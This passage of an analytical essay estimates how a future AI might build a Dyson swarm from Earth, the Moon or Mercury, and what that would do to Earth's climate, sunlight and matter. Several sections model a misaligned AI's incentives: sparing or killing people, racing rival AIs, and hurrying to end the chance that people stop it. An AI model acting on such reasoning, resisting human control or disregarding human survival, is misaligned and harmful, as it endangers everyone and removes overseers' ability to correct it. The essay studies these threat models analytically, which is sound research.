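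The head start supports part of this view. In every case in the table, Earth has the larger industry for at least the first 11 years. But that industry would need very little of Earth's matter. After ten more doublings, its machinery would weigh 10¹⁶ kg, as much as the top 2.5 cm of rock across all the land. Heat would stop growth on Earth long before rock ran short. Nearby matter is therefore a good reason to build on Earth first, but a weak reason to dig up the planet.

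A second view is that Earth would serve as a base while most of the material came from space. Davidson and Hadshar come close to this, writing that limits on matter and energy would eventually slow the growth of robots on Earth until industry could expand beyond it. The philosopher Toby Ord gives a more general reason in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), arguing that planets, solar systems and galaxies are natural stopping points for a growing civilisation because making fuller use of one seems much easier than moving up to the next. Going from the sunlight that reaches Earth to the Sun's whole output, for example, takes 31 doublings.

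Suppose the Moon supplies the material for a swarm of thin iron film that weighs 3.3 × 10²⁰ kg and orbits at Mercury's distance from the Sun. If lunar industry doubles every year, a 100-tonne seed landed today takes 52 years to grow to that mass.

Suppose the builder expands on Earth for ten years and then spends a year landing 100 million tonnes of machinery on the Moon. At 110 flights per thousand tonnes, as before, that takes 11 million Starship flights, which would use as much energy as Earth's enlarged industry consumes in seven hours. The lunar industry then needs 32 more doublings at one a year, so the plan takes 43 years in total, nine fewer than starting with the small seed. If lunar industry doubled every two years, the saving would be 29 years. Heat on the Moon might slow the last few doublings, but it would affect both plans equally.

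Delaying the launch from Earth helps only if the builder can then send a much larger shipment. In this example, sending the seed early is better if lunar industry can double in less than about six and a half months. A builder could also send a small seed first to test the machinery and a large shipment later.

Others think an early seed in space could win outright because it has so much more room to grow. This view comes from online debates about space governance, where one writer warned that a company or country might use asteroid mining to take control of the solar system. In the writer's model, an initial set of collectors grows about 80-fold in four years, so a rival starting four years after a $500 million investment would need $40 billion to catch up. The writer also noted that a swarm one thousandth complete is at least 80 per cent of the way through its schedule, which is about right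 because only ten doublings remain.

An industry in space could grow larger than one on Earth, but only if its seed survives long enough. Growing 80-fold in four years means doubling about every seven and a half months. At that pace, a 100-tonne seed would take 23 years to outgrow an industry on Earth that had warmed the planet by 12 °C. For most of that time, the owners of the much larger industry on Earth could copy the seed or destroy it.

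One critic in the same debates argued that anyone able to build self-replicating industry in space could also build it on Earth, and that rivals would all start growing at once instead of waiting a year. Another noted that debris can easily destroy thin structures in space, which would favour an AI on Earth until the balance of power shifted. The writer conceded that a later builder could place collectors closer to the Sun and shade the earlier ones. The estimate of 20 to 60 years for a full swarm is based on unpublished modelling, and the writer called it a subjective opinion.

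An early seed would therefore have the best chance if it doubled much faster than industry on Earth, if nobody noticed it, or if governments restricted growth on Earth but not in space. Otherwise, whoever controls Earth's industry could send a larger seed later and still overtake it.

### What a year's delay costs

These comparisons assume that the builder wants to finish soon. One possible reason is that the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach. In the discussion of *The industrial explosion*, a commenter put the loss at around one ten-billionth of the available resources for each year of delay. The commenter gave no derivation, but the figure probably comes from a rough argument that the universe is about ten billion years old, so slow changes in it should remove no more than about one part in ten billion of the resources each year.

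The true figure is about twice as large. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, puts the loss at "about one part in five billion" a year. The calculation is short. The region that anything leaving Earth now could ever reach has a radius of 16.5 billion light years, which shrinks by about one light year each year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so

yearly loss = 3 × 1 / 16.5 billion ≈ one part in 5.5 billion

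Slower spacecraft reach a smaller region, but Ord finds that the proportion lost each year is nearly the same at any speed above 2 per cent of light speed. A million-year delay would put about 0.02 per cent of the reachable galaxies out of reach, and a billion-year delay about 20 per cent. These figures assume that the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating, as most cosmologists expect.

A delay wastes sunlight too, but the proportion is just as small. The Sun should shine for about another five billion years, so a year's light is around one five-billionth of what remains.

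In absolute terms, Ord puts the loss from delay at three galaxies a year, or thousands of stars every second. One participant in the online discussion argued that a few extra galaxies are worth far more than the solar system, so an AI should be willing to use up the Sun to reach them sooner. The reply was that other improvements matter much more than saving a few years.

Both arguments are sound within their limits. An AI that valued every star equally, and nothing else, would give up the whole solar system to save a thousandth of a second, so it would use Earth if that made its expansion even slightly faster. But the same AI would wait a year for any gain larger than one part in five billion, such as one from a safer launch or a better spacecraft. By Ord's figures, improving the chance of success by one percentage point would justify a delay of about 50 million years.

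Greenblatt applies this to sparing people. He thinks keeping them alive would probably slow industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He estimates that sparing them would lose the AI well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach, which agrees with Ord's rate. Even a very weak preference for keeping people alive could outweigh a loss that small. He lists three exceptions: the AI might be impatient, it might be in an industrial race with other AIs, or it might fail to act on such a minor preference.

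An impatient AI that valued everything 5 per cent less for each year it had to wait would lose over 250 million times as much from a year's delay as it would from the expansion of the universe in that time. Greenblatt suggests that a weak preference might not be enough if the AI lost much more than one part in a million of the value at stake from a month's delay. A yearly discount rate of a little over 0.001 per cent, far below most human interest rates, would exceed that level. He adds that impatient AIs might be less likely to attempt a takeover, because they would gain less from it and would be more willing to accept a deal.

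Rivals are another strong reason to hurry. If two industries double every year, one that pauses for a month ends up 6 per cent smaller than the other. If they double every 16 days, it ends up only about a quarter as large. An AI that would otherwise pause to spare people might then be unwilling to do so unless its competitors agreed to the same pause.

If an AI faced a 0.1 per cent chance each year that people or another AI would stop it, ending that danger a year sooner would be worth over five million times what it loses each year to cosmic expansion. Such an AI would want to become secure quickly but could take longer to complete the swarm.

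These motives would usually favour Earth's industry at the start. An AI facing rivals or attack needs industrial capacity now, and nearly all existing capacity is on Earth. An AI that cared mainly about the next ten years would also do better on Earth in every case in the table. Space becomes the better investment for an AI that plans several decades ahead, or over a shorter period if its machines there can double within a few months.

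### How far to trust such calculations

The four quantities differ in reliability. Physicists know the masses of the planets well, and the heat limits follow from basic physics once the surface temperature is fixed. Earth's starting capacity is uncertain by perhaps a factor of ten. Nobody has measured a doubling time for industry in space, because no such industry exists. Thirty-seven doublings would take 20 months at 16 days each, or 185 years at five years each.

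*The missing half of AI futurism debates*, a July 2026 newsletter from Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, argues that researchers have thought hard about how capable AI might become but much less about how difficult particular technologies would be to build. It proposes a three-step method for such questions: define a technology precisely, state what the AI can do, and estimate the time or resources it would need.

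Exploratory engineering, including Armstrong and Sandberg's work, usually leaves out the second step. Epoch AI could think of only one public study that included it, Binder's design for a solar power system built by abundant robot labour. Davidson and Hadshar partly qualify because they assume plentiful AI workers at the level of top human experts. However, they study robots in general rather than one defined machine.

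No one appears to have applied the method to a lunar seed. Such a study might specify a 100-tonne factory that imports one ten-thousandth of its parts, assume a million AI engineers with access to ordinary workshops, and estimate how long they would need for each furnace, motor and chip. Its results would replace the two weakest entries in the comparison, the doubling time and the setup time.

Epoch AI answers the objection that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do. If a billion AIs as good as the best human experts could build something within a few years, smarter ones could too. An estimate based on human-level ability can therefore show that something is achievable, but it is less useful for ruling things out, since a smarter AI might find a method no human expert has considered.

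The newsletter gives two examples as evidence that such work can succeed. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that rockets burning liquid fuel could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before such a rocket reached space. Arthur C. Clarke described a system of three communications satellites about 19 years ahead of its time. Epoch AI admits that it chose these examples to make its point and that the failures might look much worse. Both men also showed that something was possible without showing when it would happen. A calculation that Mercury could supply a swarm is the same kind of result, but a claim that the work would take 31 years is much more ambitious.

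Forecasters on the site Metaculus have been very sceptical that work on a Dyson swarm will begin soon after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can). *Five years after AGI, will a Dyson swarm be under construction?* (will_aldred, 2024) opened on 22 July 2024. In early November 2025, the forecast from 46 participants stood at 0.3 per cent.

The median forecast on a related question on the site was that the world would use 422,000 terawatt-hours of energy a year five years after AGI, about 2.3 times what it uses today. That is fairly close to the early growth of electricity generation in Binder's detailed model. The forecasters seem to have expected fast growth on Earth but thought five years was too short for it to extend to the Sun.

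The forecast is weak evidence about what could happen over 30 years. It comes from a small group, and it predates Starship's first flight to orbit and SpaceX's published plan for factories on the Moon.

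## What happens to Earth once a swarm is being built

An AI that used Mercury or the asteroids first might not mine Earth for a long time, but Earth could still become unlivable. Industry could overheat the planet early in construction, and the finished swarm could block its sunlight. Dismantling Earth would probably come last, and it is the only one of these dangers that depends directly on which material the AI uses first.

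### Heat during the start-up

Earth's industry warms the planet wherever the swarm's material comes from, and ten more doublings of energy use could add about 12 °C.

*But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023) argues that an AI with no interest in people would kill them as a side effect of gathering resources. In a comment on the post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano called climate damage from rapid industrial growth more important and more plausible than a swarm blocking Earth's sunlight. He guessed that keeping Earth livable would slow the AI by about a month.

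The delay depends on how fast industry can grow off Earth. Suppose the AI moves its growth to the Moon after seven doublings on Earth instead of ten. Earth then warms by about 1.5 °C instead of 12 °C. Earth's industry is an eighth the size it would have been, so if the AI sends an eighth as much machinery, lunar industry needs three extra doublings. If both industries double every year, the swarm is ready on the same date. If lunar industry takes two years to double and Earth's takes one, the swarm is three years late. A delay of about a month is plausible if space industry grows nearly as fast as Earth's, or if both double within weeks.

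Greenblatt suggests in Redwood Research's notes that an AI could make Earth unlivable by boiling the oceans and still keep people alive in shelters. He expects the AI would give up less by sheltering people than by preserving Earth.

### One part in two billion of the Sun's light

Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, argues that an AI that did not care about Earth would not leave a gap in its swarm for Earth's sunlight, because the gap would leave it slightly worse off. He is responding to people who expect a superintelligent AI to spare Earth because the solar system has so much else to offer. Earth intercepts only 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, which agrees with the figure of one part in 2.2 billion on Centauri Dreams, a site about interstellar travel. Yudkowsky compares the AI to the billionaire Bernard Arnault, who would not give a stranger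 $77 just because it is the same tiny share of his $170 billion.

This argument holds if the AI is completely indifferent. Several commenters objected that Arnault does give money away and that an AI might care a little, but Yudkowsky is arguing only against the idea that the solar system's size makes Earth safe.

Another commenter argued that lighting Earth would take a far smaller share of the AI's resources than Yudkowsky's figure, perhaps by a factor of 10²⁰, because the AI could eventually use the rest of the reachable universe as well. That is right in the long run, but while the AI is building its first swarm, the Sun is the only star it has. At Ord's rate, a month's delay would lose about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ of everything within reach, more than a billion billion times the share that Earth's sunlight would take on the commenter's figure. If Christiano is right about the month, the AI would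 lose much more by protecting Earth from heat at the start than by lighting it afterwards.

Others questioned whether taking people's resources would be worth fighting them. This objection is stronger for Earth's rock than for its sunlight, because collectors near Mercury would shade Earth even if the AI did nothing on Earth.

A simple gap would let out much more sunlight than Yudkowsky's figure because, as one commenter noted, the Sun is not a point. For the Sun's whole disc to be visible from Earth, a gap at Mercury's distance would have to be about 860,000 km wide. It would let out one part in 73,000 of the Sun's output. That is 30,000 times as much as Earth receives, so nearly all of it would miss the planet, though extra collectors around Earth could catch most of this light. The AI could also close the gap and light Earth with lamps. If a third of the sunlight became power and half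 the power became light, matching today's sunlight would take about three billionths of the Sun's output.

### How quickly the light would fade

A half-built swarm dims Earth's sunlight only partly. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) gives a formula for collectors that avoid collisions but often shade each other:

share of light caught = 1 − e^(−collector area / area of the sphere)

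Such a swarm catches 63 per cent of the light if it has enough collectors to cover the sphere once. Catching 99 per cent takes 4.6 times as many.

If the swarm lies inside Earth's orbit and doubles every year, Earth's loss of sunlight grows from 1 per cent to 20 per cent in about four and a half years, and reaches 63 per cent just over two years after that. One commenter under Soares's essay thought that losing a few per cent would not make crops fail, and would be modestly surprised by a 20 per cent loss within a couple of decades. The earlier estimates of roughly 20 to 50 years for thin swarms are consistent with that, but people would have little time to prepare once the dimming became obvious.

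### Too dark or too hot

Earth would certainly be dark behind a swarm. Soares expects life there to freeze, but that might not happen, because a complete swarm has to give off as much energy as it absorbs, mostly as infrared. If the swarm lay inside Earth's orbit and radiated evenly in all directions, Earth would receive as much energy as it does now, but in a form that plants cannot use.

Earth reflects 30 per cent of sunlight but would absorb nearly all of the swarm's infrared, so it would take in about 340 watts per square metre instead of 238. Its average temperature would probably lie between 5 °C, if the air absorbs the infrared high up, and 40 °C, if the infrared reaches the ground. If the swarm sent a third of its energy elsewhere, for example in beams that push spacecraft, the average could fall to about −20 °C.

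Leaving a gap in the swarm for sunlight would overheat Earth. A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that the planet would then receive the swarm's infrared as well as normal sunlight. The heat-balance formula used earlier for industry gives a warming of about 70 °C. The builder would have to aim its waste heat away from Earth or put an infrared shield in front of the planet. The commenter expected either to require few extra resources.

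Peters concluded that life on Earth could survive a swarm of solar cells only if the swarm lay beyond Earth's orbit. Inside the orbit, the cells would either run too hot to work well or block too much of Earth's sunlight. But a swarm outside the orbit would surround Earth with warm panels. Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable* reports Peters's finding that a complete swarm would warm Earth by 140 °C. pv magazine writes that a swarm beyond Earth's orbit would not endanger life, but that can be true only of a partial swarm or one with some way to cool the planet.

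The table combines Peters's two results with estimates from the heat-balance formula. The estimates leave out the extra water vapour in warmer air, so the hot cases would probably be even hotter.

| Swarm | Sunlight on Earth | Average temperature on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, at Mercury's distance | none | about 5 to 40 °C |
| The same, with a gap for Earth | normal | about 85 °C |
| Complete, outside Earth's orbit (Peters) | normal | about 155 °C |
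| Complete, at 2.13 times Earth's distance | normal | about 80 °C |
| 22 per cent complete, at 2.13 times Earth's distance (Peters) | normal | less than 3 °C above today's |

The formula reproduces Peters's 140 °C for a sphere at about 1.2 times Earth's distance from the Sun. For the partial swarm, it gives about 8 °C of warming if the panels radiate equally from both faces. Peters's figure for the swarm is lower, probably because the panels have a black coating on their outer side, which radiates more of their heat away from Earth.

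An AI short of material would have little reason to choose the partial design, because the same coverage at Mercury's distance needs far less silicon. The swarm that needs the least material would therefore leave Earth dark.

People could survive the loss of sunlight with a small supply of power. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts. Growing their food under lamps would take 80 terawatts if 1 per cent of the electricity ended up as food. That is about four times the world's present energy use, but only 0.05 per cent of the sunlight Earth now intercepts. A commenter suggested nuclear and geothermal power as alternatives to the Sun. These might keep people alive, but not forests or ocean life.

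### What Earth's matter would cost

Earth's strong gravity would do little to protect it. Taking the whole planet apart requires an average of 42 megajoules (MJ) per kilogram. If a collector weighs 100 grams per square metre, the material for each square metre takes 4.2 MJ to lift, and at Earth's distance from the Sun that area catches as much sunlight in 51 minutes. On Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions, under which only a thirtieth of the sunlight goes into lifting, collecting enough takes about a day. While most of the Sun's light is still uncollected, the energy needed to lift Earth's matter is therefore small compared with what that matter could collect.

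A builder making only collectors would run out of sunlight to catch long before it needed Earth. At Mercury's distance and 100 grams per square metre, a swarm that catches 99 per cent of the Sun's light weighs 1.9 × 10²² kg, which is 6 per cent of Mercury's mass or about a quarter of the Moon's. As the swarm fills up, old collectors increasingly shade new ones. At 99 per cent, an extra collector still needs only three and a half days to gather as much energy as it took to lift it, but even a whole planet's worth of new collectors could add no more than the last 1 per cent of the light.

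Further matter would then be useful mainly for computers, radiators, data storage or fuel. Computers and radiators could use a great deal of it, because larger radiators let the same computers run cooler, and cooler computers can in principle do more computation per joule. Data storage needs mass but little power.

Fuel is a poor reason to take Earth. Fusing all the deuterium in the oceans would release no more energy than the Sun emits in half a day. Soares points out that an AI could burn the biosphere as well as use the Sun, and recalls that the living matter on a square metre holds about as much energy as ten days of sunlight on that area. The earlier estimate for all living matter gives only about six days per square metre of land.

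### How long dismantling would take

Orion's Arm's *Planetary Resource Extraction and Disassembly*, part of a shared science-fiction project, says a civilisation with the Sun's full output could dismantle an Earth-sized planet in about 22 days. The Sun would supply enough energy, but machines on the ground could not get rid of the heat. The project warns of this and describes the last stages as resembling a miniature star.

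The radiating-surface formula from *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* gives much longer disassembly times for Earth than for Mercury. At 2,000 kelvin, Earth's whole surface would radiate 4.6 × 10²⁰ watts, about a millionth of the Sun's output.

| Surface temperature | 50% efficient | 90% efficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 270,000 years | 30,000 years |
| 2,000 K | 17,000 years | 1,900 years |
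| 3,000 K | 3,400 years | 380 years |

As at Mercury, the shrinking surface would make these times about two thirds longer, and radiators held high above the ground would shorten them.

If a builder removes only the outer layers, the need to shed waste heat does not favour Mercury over Earth. Lifting a kilogram off Earth takes seven times as much energy as lifting one off Mercury, but Earth has nearly seven times the surface area to radiate heat from. At the same temperature and efficiency, a builder could therefore remove about the same mass per year from either planet. The thin iron swarm described earlier would require lifting 3.3 × 10²⁰ kg of rock. At 1,000 kelvin and 50 per cent efficiency, lifting that much from Earth would take about 23 years and lower the planet's surface by some 230 metres.

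But Earth has oceans and air. If Earth were heated that far, the oceans would become a thick layer of steam that kept the ground from radiating heat into space, so the builder would have to remove or contain the water first. The oceans weigh four times as much as the thin swarm. Mercury has no oceans and almost no air, and early collectors built there would take much less time to gather as much energy as was used to lift them.

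No builder could take much of Earth and keep it habitable. If waste heat from launching material could warm the planet by no more than 12 °C, Earth could supply only about 10¹⁷ kg a year, even at 90 per cent efficiency. At that rate, the thin swarm would take more than 3,000 years to build.

### Whether Earth adds anything after Mercury

In the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*, one commenter suspected that Earth would be destroyed but argued that the economics were not obvious. An AI would have a limited number of machines at any moment, and tearing up Earth might not be the best use of them, since Mercury might provide enough material for a swarm and Earth already had useful infrastructure.

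Another commenter replied that an AI short of machines would build more, and that more planetary material would mean more self-copying probes to send to other stars. The AI would therefore not stop at Mercury just because it had enough material for a swarm.

The point about machines is convincing over long periods, because a shortage lasts only a few doublings. The strength of the point about probes depends on their speed. Accelerating one kilogram to half the speed of light takes at least 1.4 × 10¹⁶ joules, so the Sun's whole output for a year could launch about 9 × 10¹⁷ kg, a thousandth of the mass of Ceres. A programme launching probes that fast would run short of energy long before it ran short of matter. At 1 per cent of light speed, a year's output could launch slightly more than the mass of the asteroid belt, so a planet's matter might be useful.

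Earth would add a great deal of material for computers and radiators. It has only 0.2 per cent of the mass of all the planets, but about half the combined mass of the rocky planets and the Moon, and 18 times Mercury's mass. Venus is the closest substitute, with 82 per cent of Earth's mass, but a builder would have to deal with its thick, hot atmosphere.

Earth's infrastructure would lose much of its value once industry in space had overtaken industry on Earth. By the time the thin swarm was complete, even an Earth industry that had doubled ten times would have only a thirty-thousandth of the swarm's mass. Even if an AI kept the factories, it would not need to keep the climate fit for people.
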